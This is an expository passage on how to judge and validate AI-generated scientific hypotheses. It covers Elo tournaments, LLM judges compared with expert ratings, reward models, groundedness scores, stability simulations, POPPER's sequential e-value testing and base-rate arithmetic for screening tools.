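A tournament needs fewer comparisons. It keeps a running rating for each hypothesis, and can spend most of its comparisons on newcomers and leaders. Co-Scientist uses the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *a* and *b*, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

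*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

When A leads by 200 points, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316 ≈ 0.76.

After each comparison, A's rating changes by *K* × (result − *E*), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls how much ratings change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Co-Scientist starts every new hypothesis at 1,200 points. With *K* = 32, a common value in chess, a new hypothesis that beats one rated 1,400 gains 32 × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 24 points. If it loses, its rating drops by about 8 points.

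The 76 per cent is a forecast of the judge's choices, not a measure of whether a hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis in a tournament describes a way to toughen epoxy and none of them works, one will still finish first, perhaps 200 points ahead of the next. Ratings are also meaningful only within one tournament. Expected results depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. A hypothesis about leukaemia rated 1,500 in one tournament is therefore not necessarily better than one about epoxy rated 1,300 in another.

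More comparisons make a ranking more stable but not always more accurate. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a league in which candidate answers to a question are compared with one another. With two models sharing the work, accuracy on GPQA's science questions rose from 45 to 53 per cent as the number of candidates grew to 16. But the mathematical guarantee of success holds only for questions on which the judge favours correct answers on average. The same limit applies to a simple majority vote. The majority of 25 independent comparisons is right about 85 per cent of the time if the judge picks the true hypothesis 60 per cent of the time, but only about 15 per cent of the time if the judge picks it 40 per cent of the time.

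### Co-Scientist's ratings and its expert check

Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses from each Co-Scientist run into ten groups by when they were generated. For each group, they took the best tournament rating and the average of the top ten ratings, then averaged each measure over 203 research goals. Both measures rose steadily from the earliest group to the latest.

Later hypotheses build on earlier winners and on the judge's criticisms, so the rise in Elo ratings shows that the system gets better at writing what its judge prefers, which may or may not be better science. Google Research has some evidence that higher ratings reflect better answers, since answers to GPQA questions with higher Elo ratings were more often correct. But those questions have known answers, which a model may have partly memorized. Google Research also cautions, in a chart caption, that the Elo rating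 is not based on an independent ground truth.

Seven experts supplied a smaller set of 15 biomedical goals and their own best guesses at solutions. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually scored higher than these guesses and the answers of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, but again only on Co-Scientist's own rating.

For 11 of the goals, the experts ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing which system had produced which answer. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking. With 11 goals, chance alone typically moves such an average by about a third of a rank, so the result is compatible with the experts having no preference. Four LLM judges, in contrast, all ranked Co-Scientist first across the 15 goals. The experts also rated the impact of Co-Scientist's proposals at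 3.09 out of 5. Gottweis and colleagues say that these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

### Asking scientists about their own papers

Bao and colleagues compared models with experts on a much larger scale. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science posted after 2023. A language model extracted the scientific puzzle, the background and the hypotheses from each paper. A filter then discarded any background that revealed the hypotheses. Each of 26 models proposed as many hypotheses as the paper contained, using only the puzzle and background.

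The team invited authors to judge hypotheses about their own papers. Each author received five, chosen to differ as much as possible from one another, and rated how novel, feasible and probable each was and how willing they would be to pursue it. Of 6,749 participants, 5,259 gave usable answers, which produced 25,139 sets of ratings.

Authors proposed a null hypothesis, such as "aligning the platelets makes no difference to impact energy", in 0.8 per cent of the papers. Every model did so far less often, as did a research agent with live web search. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where authors had proposed a null, no model proposed one. Publication bias in the training text is a plausible cause. Training models to please users is another, but models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls.

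The comparison favours the authors somewhat, because they may have seen preliminary results before writing down their hypotheses. A user can turn any generated hypothesis into a null by adding "no", but it is harder to know where a null would surprise people, because that requires knowing what a field expects.

Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of this tendency in the literature. In medicine and social science, the share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing is consistent with language models causing the rise, but other changes could also explain it. When a model polished old abstracts, their null statements remained, so editing alone is an unlikely cause.

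Models that answer immediately produced similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, produced a wider range, and their variety did not differ significantly from that of the human authors. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made two models' ideas less varied, but the two results need not conflict, because Chen and colleagues counted types of idea while the survey measured the distance between embeddings. Ten proposals that each connect a different pair of fields can have embeddings that are far apart and still all count as one type of idea, a bridge between fields.

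The scientists themselves tended to prefer safe ideas. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses in general, although they did not rate them as worse. All participants knew that a model had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their answers.

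### How far LLM judges agree with experts

Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web) the same rating guide as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' by more than 0.35 on any property, a level that accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation (0.35²). Nobody measured how closely a second scientist's ratings of the same hypotheses would have matched the first's, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between people. All three judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

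The judges placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. Telling the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points on the nine-point scale.

DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the model-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bias towards model-written text may not fully explain the gap, since the human reviewers in the first Stanford study also found model ideas more novel, though by a smaller margin.

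In a second test, each judge predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The last row shows the average across the four fields for a model the team trained for the task.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, separate scores | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct comparison | 53 | 58 | 60 |
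| o4-mini Deep Research, separate scores | 43 | 41 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research, direct comparison | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Trained reward model | 63 | 61 | 66 |

A judge that gives both hypotheses a 7 has picked no winner, and such ties probably count as errors. A figure below 50 therefore does not mean that the judge usually scored the worse hypothesis higher. Direct comparison removes the ties, but the judges changed their choices when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

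The team also tried several novelty formulas, including a distance between embeddings like the one novelty checkers use. The formulas predicted the scientists' novelty ratings about as well as chance. They measured distance from the paper's background rather than from the whole literature, so a formula that compared hypotheses with more papers might do better.

### Learning from expert preferences

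A reward model is a language model that developers train to give higher scores to text that people prefer. Bao and colleagues trained theirs from Qwen3-14B, an open model, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. If the reward model gives two hypotheses the scores *r* and *s*, it predicts that the scientist prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*s* − *r*)).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. Elo calculates a hypothesis's rating from its wins and losses, while a reward model computes the score from the text, so a reward model can score a hypothesis that has never been in a comparison. The team also made the training depend on the gap between the two ratings, so that a 9 against a 2 counted for more than a 6 against a 5.

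The reward model beat every judge that scored hypotheses separately, in all four fields. It beat the best direct comparison by only about 2 points for novelty and feasibility and 5 for probability. A version trained only on biology did better in that field, reaching 69 per cent for novelty.

Bao and colleagues point out that these figures exceed the 61 per cent agreement between reviewers of the same conference papers, but that does not make the model better than a reviewer. Suppose each reviewer independently picks the better paper with probability *p*. Two reviewers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.61 when *p* is about 0.73. A perfect judge would therefore match a single reviewer about 73 per cent of the time, and the reward model falls short of that. Reviewing whole papers is also a different task from rating hypotheses.

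A reward model learns current taste, including the preference for probable and familiar ideas. It can help predict what colleagues will want to work on. A developer who used it to train a generator would probably get more of the ideas scientists already have.

### Feasibility with and without evidence

A language model might judge claims more accurately with evidence in its prompt. Mohammadi and colleagues asked five models whether scientific claims were feasible, which in this dataset mostly means true. They tested each model with the claim alone, with a description of the experiments in the source paper, with the outcomes of those experiments, and with both. The table gives accuracy in per cent on materials-science claims from Jansen and colleagues' dataset. It omits the condition with both because adding the experiments to the outcomes barely changed the results.

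| Model | Claim alone | With experiments | With outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 70 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 55 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 53 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 57 | 66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 57 | 66 |

Four of the five models did worse after reading descriptions of the experiments. The same four did better with descriptions on a second dataset, which contains only supported claims, so the right answer is always "feasible". GPT-4o's accuracy on it rose from 79 to 98 per cent. Descriptions of experiments therefore seem to make these models answer "feasible" more often, whether or not the claim is true. This is a problem for screening because a generated proposal usually includes a detailed plan for an experiment but cannot include its outcome.

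Outcomes did not clearly improve accuracy, although Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that they tend to. In the table, accuracy with outcomes rose by 1 to 4 points for three models and fell by 1 or 2 points for the other two, all within the usual variation between runs. Outcomes did much less harm than experiments, but the lack of a clear benefit is surprising because they came from the same papers as the claims. The five models also ended up at nearly the same accuracy, so the extracted outcomes probably often lacked the result that the claim was about.

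Incomplete evidence could be worse than none. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 67 per cent of the time when given only the claim, but 48 per cent when also given a random half of the experiments. A laboratory that gives a model judge retrieved papers should therefore check that the text includes the results and not only the methods.

### Confidence in predicted outcomes

A weak judge would still be useful if its confidence reliably indicated when it was right, because a laboratory could then act on its confident answers and ignore the rest. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues) tested this with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from studies published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up, and the model predicts the result by choosing among options, writing a short text or giving a number.

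The models answered between 14 and 26 per cent of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent. Models and experts also stated how confident they were and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

The experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they considered infeasible to predict, and about 80 per cent on those they considered feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent even when the models reported high confidence and high feasibility. Experts can still rarely rely on their feasibility judgements to skip an experiment. If they were right on 80 per cent of the feasible questions and 20 per cent overall, they can have considered at most a quarter of the questions feasible.

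Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 points on average, but they usually did worse when they wrote their own background first. A scientist who wants a prediction can therefore expect more from giving the model a few relevant facts than from asking it to recall what it knows.

The strongest models in the test, such as Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out in late 2025. In Igoe and colleagues' tests on laboratory biology, newer models also had trouble with confidence.

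### Ranking by probability

In August 2026, Rajwal and colleagues tried ranking hypotheses without asking a model for its opinion. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. They placed a paper's background and research question in front of a hypothesis and computed

score = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token),

where the sum runs over the *n* tokens of the hypothesis. A low score means that the model finds the wording predictable. A second version uses the raw numbers that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities.

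The test covered 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines, each with its real hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives. Guessing would put the real hypothesis first 6 per cent of the time. Seven open models did so 33 per cent of the time on average with either version of the score. When the team asked GPT-5 to list the five most plausible hypotheses, it put the real one first 17 per cent of the time. The raw scores of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, put it first 53 per cent of the time. This was the best result from 14 combinations of model and score, so it probably overstates how well the method would work on new papers.

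GPT-5's score in head-to-head comparisons understates its performance. The real hypothesis beat an alternative only 37 per cent of the time, which is below chance. But GPT-5 listed only five hypotheses, and the scoring put the real one last whenever it was missing from the list. Spreading the missing ones evenly over places 6 to 16 instead raises the figure to about 57 per cent. The open models still lead, with 69 to 74 per cent for the first version.

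Oddly, a model with a billion parameters was best at recognising the real hypotheses. Rajwal and colleagues suggest that these may be better written than the alternatives, in which case the score partly measures style. Removing the background and the question from the prompt would test this, because a real hypothesis that still ranked first could only have done so because of its wording. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, since the training data of the two small Llama models ended before the papers appeared. Even if the method measures plausibility, it ranks predictable hypotheses above surprising ones, and a laboratory looking for surprising ones would have to allow for that when using the ranking.

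### One model as critic and grader

*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* describes a small study in which a model graded work it had helped to shape. A Mistral model proposed solutions to two problems, seawater desalination and parliamentary deadlock. Gemini 3.1 Pro criticised the proposals over eight rounds, and the Mistral model revised them. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded the final versions for feasibility from 1 to 3, with 2 or more counting as feasible.

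The grader passed 94.4 per cent of the full system's proposals and 93.6 per cent of those produced without web search for the critic. Either the search hardly affected feasibility, or the grader could not detect the difference. One proposal from the version without search supports the second explanation. It would separate salt from seawater by firing ions through magnetic fields of more than 10 tesla, several times the strength of a hospital scanner. The grader gave it a 2, although the study describes the idea as very vulnerable to turbulent mixing and problems of scale.

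After eight rounds of criticism from Gemini, a proposal has answered the objections that Gemini can raise. A high grade from Gemini mostly confirms this, and Gemini will probably miss the same problems as a grader that it missed as a critic. A different grading model helps only if it makes different mistakes. A review by an engineer who knows magnets, or a calculation of the energy needed per litre of water, provides a check that does not depend on Gemini's knowledge.

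### Using the scores

Even a weak judge can improve a choice among many hypotheses. Suppose that 10 of a laboratory's 100 hypotheses are true, and it can test 20. Choosing at random finds two true hypotheses on average. A judge that scores a true hypothesis above a false one 61 per cent of the time finds about three, if its scores for true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of the same width. The improvement costs very little money, but the laboratory never tests the other seven true hypotheses. The 61 per cent figure also comes from a measure of agreement with experts, and agreement with the truth may be lower.

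The scores are therefore better for deciding which hypotheses to read first than for permanently rejecting any. A laboratory can reserve four of its 20 tests for hypotheses drawn at random from the rest of the list. If these succeed as often as the top-ranked ones, the ranking isn't helping.

*NeuriCo* describes 180 runs of research agents on more than 60 machine-learning ideas. It reports that the agents carried out experiments well but "cannot judge research quality". It makes sense to give models the parts of the work that a person can check quickly.

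| Question | Work for a model | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Are two hypotheses the same? | Group likely duplicates | A reader, for doubtful pairs |
| Is the plan complete? | List missing doses, controls and comparisons | Someone who has run similar experiments |
| Is the idea new? | Find the nearest papers | A search part by part, and a specialist |
| Can this laboratory do it? | Compare the plan with a list of equipment | A technician and the suppliers |
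| Will the effect appear? | Give reasons for and against | A calculation, a database or the experiment |

Before relying on a judge, a laboratory can test it on 20 pairs of its own unpublished hypotheses, each pairing one that held up in an experiment with one that failed. The judge should see every pair in both orders, and an answer that changes with the order should count as wrong. Random guessing would get 15 or more pairs right about 2 per cent of the time. If the judge gets 11 right, the laboratory has no good evidence that it is better than chance, and could just as well start with the cheapest experiments.

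## Checking hypotheses against databases, simulations and statistical tests

External validation tools are databases, simulators, calculations and statistical tests whose results do not come from the model that generated the hypothesis. They cost far less than a laboratory experiment, but each checks only one consequence of a hypothesis.

| Tool | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
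| Knowledge base | Publications support the claim | Whether the publications are right |
| Genetic dependency screen | Cells in a dish need the gene to survive | Whether a drug that blocks the gene's product helps a patient |
| Docking | A molecule fits a pocket in a protein, by an approximate formula | Whether it binds in reality, and whether it enters cells |
| Materials simulation | A compound has a lower computed energy than its known competitors | Whether anyone can make it |
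| Synthesis planner | A route to a molecule exists on paper | Whether each step works, and how much product it yields |
| Existing dataset | Two quantities vary together in these data | Whether one causes the other |

A check can also wrongly reject a hypothesis. Many docking programs hold the protein almost rigid, so they can reject a molecule that the real protein would change shape to fit.

ChemCrow, which King describes as a language model connected to specialist chemical tools, includes a synthesis planner. The planner works backwards from the desired molecule, splitting it into simpler ones until it reaches chemicals that suppliers sell. It learns which splits are plausible from published reactions. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* (Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues, 2026) describes these records as sparse and uneven. Failed reactions are rarely published, so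 a planner may suggest a step that chemists have already tried without success.

### TruthHypo and KnowHD

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models' hypotheses agree with later research. Its test, TruthHypo, has 2,024 questions. Each names a pair, such as a chemical and a gene, and the model must predict whether the relation between them is positive, negative or absent. The answers come from PubTator 3.0, a knowledge graph of relations that software extracted from biomedical papers. The models could consult papers and relations from before 2023, and the relations they had to predict first appeared in 2024 or later and were reported in more than one paper.

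GPT-4o answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly from memory and 67 per cent when given both the older graph and papers. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 43 per cent from memory and 40 per cent when given the same material. Always giving the most common answer for each type of pair would have scored 41 per cent. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

A third of the correct answers are "no relation", which here means that the graph contains no link between the two entities. Researchers may not have looked for one, so a model that correctly predicted an undiscovered relation would be marked wrong.

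KnowHD, the detector that Xiong and colleagues built alongside the test, scores the reasoning behind a hypothesis. A language model splits the hypothesis and its rationale into single claims. The program retrieves papers, graph relations or both for each claim, and the model judges whether they fully support it. The score is

groundedness = supported claims / all claims.

Suppose a model argues that parallel platelets toughen epoxy because ceramic platelets are stiff, epoxy is brittle, a magnet can align the platelets, and aligned platelets stop cracks. If papers support every claim except the last, the score, which is the fraction of claims supported, is 3/4 = 0.75. The formula weights the four claims equally, even though the whole argument depends on the last one. Adding another textbook fact would raise the score to 0.8.

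Groundedness helped to pick out correct answers. With both sources, GPT-4o-mini was right on 61 per cent of the questions about chemicals and genes, but on 73 per cent of those where its groundedness exceeded 80 per cent. When Xiong and colleagues had it write five hypotheses per question and kept the best-grounded one, its accuracy across all questions rose from about 60 to 63 per cent. When the model worked from memory alone, a majority vote among the five was slightly more accurate than choosing by groundedness.

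The evidence from open-ended hypotheses is weaker. Two experts compared 54 pairs, each with a well-grounded and a poorly grounded hypothesis, and judged the well-grounded one more likely to be true in 32 of them (59 per cent). Xiong and colleagues report *p* = 0.027, but that figure is consistent with counting every pair twice. If each pair is counted once, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

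Groundedness also conflicts with novelty. A new hypothesis usually contains at least one step that nobody has published, so a filter that requires full support will favour conclusions that already follow from the literature. Reading the list of unsupported claims is more useful, because those claims need an experiment.

### Predicted compounds that did not form

In materials science, the standard check is a simulation of stability. Density functional theory, a method from quantum physics, gives a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. A program then compares this energy with the lowest energy that any mixture of competing compounds could have with the same elements in the same proportions. Those lowest energies form the convex hull. A compound on the hull should not break down into competing compounds, at least at absolute zero.

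Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list on or near the convex hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and identified the products by X-ray diffraction. No language model proposed these compounds, but a model that checked its ideas against the databases would have found all 34 listed as stable or nearly stable.

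| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, or another ordered structure of the same composition | 8 |
| A solid in which some elements mixed at random | 11 |
| Several separate phases | 11 |
| Products the team could not identify | 4 |

Three of the eight successes were compounds that chemists had already reported, and only three were entirely new. Three of the mixed solids might have the predicted structure after all, because the ordered and disordered versions fit their X-ray patterns equally well.

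GdFeGe₃, a compound of gadolinium, iron and germanium, was a good candidate that failed in the furnace, where it split into three known phases. Two databases had put its energy 19 and 31 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom below that of the competing compounds, comfortable margins for this set, and a separate model had estimated its chance of disorder at only 1 per cent. Further calculations showed that every predicted structure with an energy below that of the competing compounds was dynamically unstable, meaning a small push would make the atoms move to a different arrangement.

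The databases also gave conflicting results for 14 of the 31 compounds listed in more than one, with the same compound stable in one database and unstable in another. Checking a second database takes little effort and would have revealed these conflicts.

Di Gianluca and colleagues found a simple filter that removes most of the failures without losing any of the successes. It keeps compounds that have a disorder probability below 0.2, lie below the hull in one particular database and are dynamically stable. Eight of the 11 compounds that met these criteria formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the team chose the filter after seeing the results, so it will probably do less well on new compounds.

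Success also depends on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. Failure in an arc furnace does not prove that a compound is impossible. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) points out that a material that does not form by one method may form by another, for example from solution.

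The hull can also reject materials that people can make. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts indefinitely. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports synthesised materials across a broad range of energies above the hull. It proposes a model that learns from known materials which structures chemists can make. *Thermodynamic assessment* concludes that such models probably do no better at present than stability calculations. Some filter is still necessary, because predicted crystals outnumber synthesised ones more than tenfold, according to *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025). That pipeline reduced 4.4 million simulated structures to 24 candidates.

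Testing predictions by synthesis requires a clear definition of success. Di Gianluca and colleagues recount how Szymanski and colleagues announced 41 new compounds from 58 predictions. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none was new, mostly because the products were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In a correction, Szymanski and colleagues revised the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform. They had also counted partly disordered versions as successes.

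### POPPER and e-values

A claim such as "this gene regulates that protein" is too broad for one test, but researchers can test some of its consequences against existing data. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests such consequences step by step.

1. A design agent reads the hypothesis and the column names of the available data tables, but not the data. It proposes a consequence to test, along with the matching null hypothesis.
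2. Another language model checks that the test is relevant, and the program discards tests that are not.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.
4. The program combines the *p*-value with earlier ones, then either stops or asks for another test.

Step 4 needs care. Suppose the program accepted a hypothesis as soon as any test gave *p* below 0.1. With five independent tests, a false hypothesis would pass 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent of the time. POPPER instead converts each *p*-value into an e-value,

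*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

For κ = 0.5, the e-value is 0.5/√*p*, so a *p*-value of 1 gives 0.5 and a *p*-value of 0.01 gives 5. The program multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false positives. With α = 0.1, the product must reach 10.

An e-value behaves like the payout of a bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each test. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's average holding never exceeds £1, no matter how many tests there are or when the gambler stops. The chance of holding £10 or more is at most one in ten, because a higher chance would push the average above £1.

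Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. Their published products match κ = 0.5 if the failed third test counts as *p* = 1.

| Test | *p* | *e* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity correlate with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
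| Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's? | None (test failed) | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare ZAP70 mutations go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product passes 10, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. The conclusion is correct, because T cells, a type of immune cell, need ZAP70 to start making interleukin-2. But the second test should not have counted. POPPER's guarantee requires the correlation to be absent if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2. ZAP70 and many of the pathway's genes are active in T cells, so tissues with more T cells would show more of both whether or not one regulates the other. Without this test, the product would have been 0.5 × 0.5 × 23.1 ≈ 5.8, and POPPER would have had to continue testing.

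The team measured error rates on three sets of hypotheses, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and α = 0.1.

| Hypotheses | False ones accepted | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (six fields, including sociology and biology) | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Genes that regulate interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Genes that regulate interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

Without the relevance check, POPPER accepted 34 per cent of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. When it used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, it accepted 78 per cent even with the check. Nine computational biologists had error rates similar to POPPER's and took almost ten times as long, but they completed only 18 tasks in total, too few to establish that they and POPPER are equally accurate.

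The false hypotheses came from shuffling columns of the data. Shuffling breaks real relationships, but it probably also breaks misleading ones such as the T-cell correlation. POPPER may therefore accept more false hypotheses on unshuffled data than the table shows.

### Whether agents calculate valid *p*-values

POPPER's guarantee also requires valid *p*-values. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents produce them, using 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task had a question, a dataset and an expert-checked answer, and the agent had to choose the statistical method. On the harder half of the tasks, GPT-5.4 drew the right conclusion about significance in 58 per cent of cases, and its *p*-value was also close to the reference value in only 30 per cent. On the easier half, these figures were 93 and 65 per cent. A wrong conclusion is more serious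 than a different *p*-value, which is not always a mistake because some tasks allow more than one defensible method.

In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations contain a higher proportion of cancer cells. It detected a few extreme values but still fitted a straight line, and reported a highly significant relationship. A rank-based test, which is much less sensitive to extreme values, found no significant relationship. Miao and colleagues trained a small open model, Fisher-R1, on simulated datasets with known answers. On the harder tasks, 66 per cent of its conclusions were correct, which is still too low for unsupervised use.

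Mistakes can also enter before the statistical test. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) describe several in *OpenScientist*, their account of an agent that analyses biomedical data. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, the agent read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people with no brain scan on record as having a negative scan. It also treated duplicate records as separate people, which makes *p*-values too small. The team found these errors by running the analysis ten times and checking the scripts. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that generated code can also train a model on the data meant for testing it, and that no later correction can repair the resulting *p*-values.

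In a study of another disease, multiple myeloma, Roberts and colleagues used two controls that any laboratory can copy. The agent formed hypotheses from data on 99 patients, then tested them on a separate dataset of 162 samples and on a scrambled one. The hypotheses held up in the separate dataset, which guards against patterns peculiar to the first group of patients. The agent rejected them in the scrambled dataset, a check that it doesn't simply find support for everything.

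*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents should mainly look for ways a claim can fail. An agent can produce many plausible analyses of the same data, and readers never see the ones that would have refuted the claim. In practice, this means asking first for the test that could most damage the claim and recording every test the agent runs.

### How many of the passing hypotheses are true

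Most of the hypotheses a tool accepts can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose a model generates 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 per cent are true. A tool passes 80 per cent of the true ones (its sensitivity) and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones (its specificity). On average, it accepts 80 true hypotheses and 990 false ones, so only about 7.5 per cent of those it accepts are true. If a second tool with the same rates and independent errors then checks the accepted hypotheses, 64 true and 99 false ones remain on average, so about 39 per cent are true.

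| Stage | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one tool | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| After two independent tools | 64 | 99 | 39% |

Most of the hypotheses that pass the first tool are false because there were so many false ones to begin with. Each tool multiplies the odds of truth by

sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8,

which takes them from 1:99 to 8:99 and then to 64:99. POPPER's rates for interleukin-2 give a factor of 0.58 / 0.082 ≈ 7. If 1 per cent of the hypotheses it received were true, about 7 per cent of those it accepted would be.

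The tools also discard true hypotheses. Two tools together lose 36 of the 100 true ones. Adding a third would raise the share of true hypotheses among those that pass to 84 per cent, but the three together would lose almost half of the 100. Improving the generator avoids this loss. If 10 per cent of its hypotheses were true, a single tool would raise the share to 47 per cent, more than two tools achieve in the table.

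### Two tools that share a literature

A second tool for checking hypotheses is useful only if it rejects false hypotheses that the first one accepted. If both depend on the same papers, a mistake in those papers can lead both to accept a false hypothesis.

Human papillomavirus is the main cause of cervical cancer, but before 1983 many researchers suspected herpes simplex virus. In *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models*, Moore, Freeman and colleagues (2026) had a model compare the two explanations using only abstracts from a given period. Scores below 50 favoured herpes and scores above 50 favoured papillomavirus. The average score was 21.9 for 1975 to 1982, then rose to 62 in 1983, when Harald zur Hausen and colleagues proposed papillomavirus, and to 82 in 1984. The scores favoured the better explanation 12 years before an official consensus,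 but only once the evidence had been published. In 1980, a knowledge graph built from the same abstracts would probably also have linked herpes to the cancer, and a groundedness score would have supported the link.

In the screening example, if the second tool passes exactly the same hypotheses as the first, the share of true ones stays at 7.5 per cent. If instead half of the 990 remaining false hypotheses rest on errors in papers that both tools use, the second tool passes all 495 of these and about 50 of the others. It also passes 64 true hypotheses, so the true share is 64 / (64 + 545) ≈ 11 per cent, far below 39 per cent.

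KnowHD's two sources overlap because PubTator's graph comes from biomedical papers whose abstracts KnowHD also searches. Using both helps to find support that one misses, but agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Language models are trained on the same literature, so they also reflect its shortage of null results.

A laboratory can measure how much two tools' errors overlap by running both on hypotheses that its own experiments have refuted. Suppose it has 50 such hypotheses and each tool passes 10. If the tools' errors were independent, about 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 hypotheses would pass both. If eight pass both, the second tool adds very little, and the laboratory would do better to choose a second tool that uses a different kind of evidence.

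### Keeping DepMap out of the search

A check also loses its value if the generator can use it to choose its answers. *HypoEvolve* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using two databases, DepMap and Open Targets, only at the end. DepMap collects experiments in which researchers switched off genes in cancer cell lines and measured how well the cells survived. Open Targets combines genetic, clinical and published evidence about links between genes and diseases.

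HypoEvolve looks for existing drugs that might treat a given cancer. A model reads papers and writes six hypotheses, each naming one of 61 drugs. It then combines and alters them to produce six more, compares all 12 in pairs, and keeps the best six. After three such rounds, the system submits its top hypothesis. The team looks up the drug's targets in DepMap only after this submission.

Liu and colleagues first had to correct the DepMap score, because some genes are essential to nearly all cells and a drug aimed at one of them scores well for every cancer. On the raw score, the answer "thalidomide" would have come first or tied for first in 30 of 31 cancers. They therefore subtracted each gene's typical importance across all cancers from its importance in the cancer in question. Thalidomide's score for acute myeloid leukaemia fell from 1.00 to 0.004, while imatinib kept a score of 0.97 for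 chronic myelogenous leukaemia, which it treats very effectively.

On this corrected score, HypoEvolve averaged 0.171 across 26 cancers, compared with 0.039 for a single prompt and 0.115 for the best of the other methods. It scored higher than the single prompt in 19 cancers and lower in seven.

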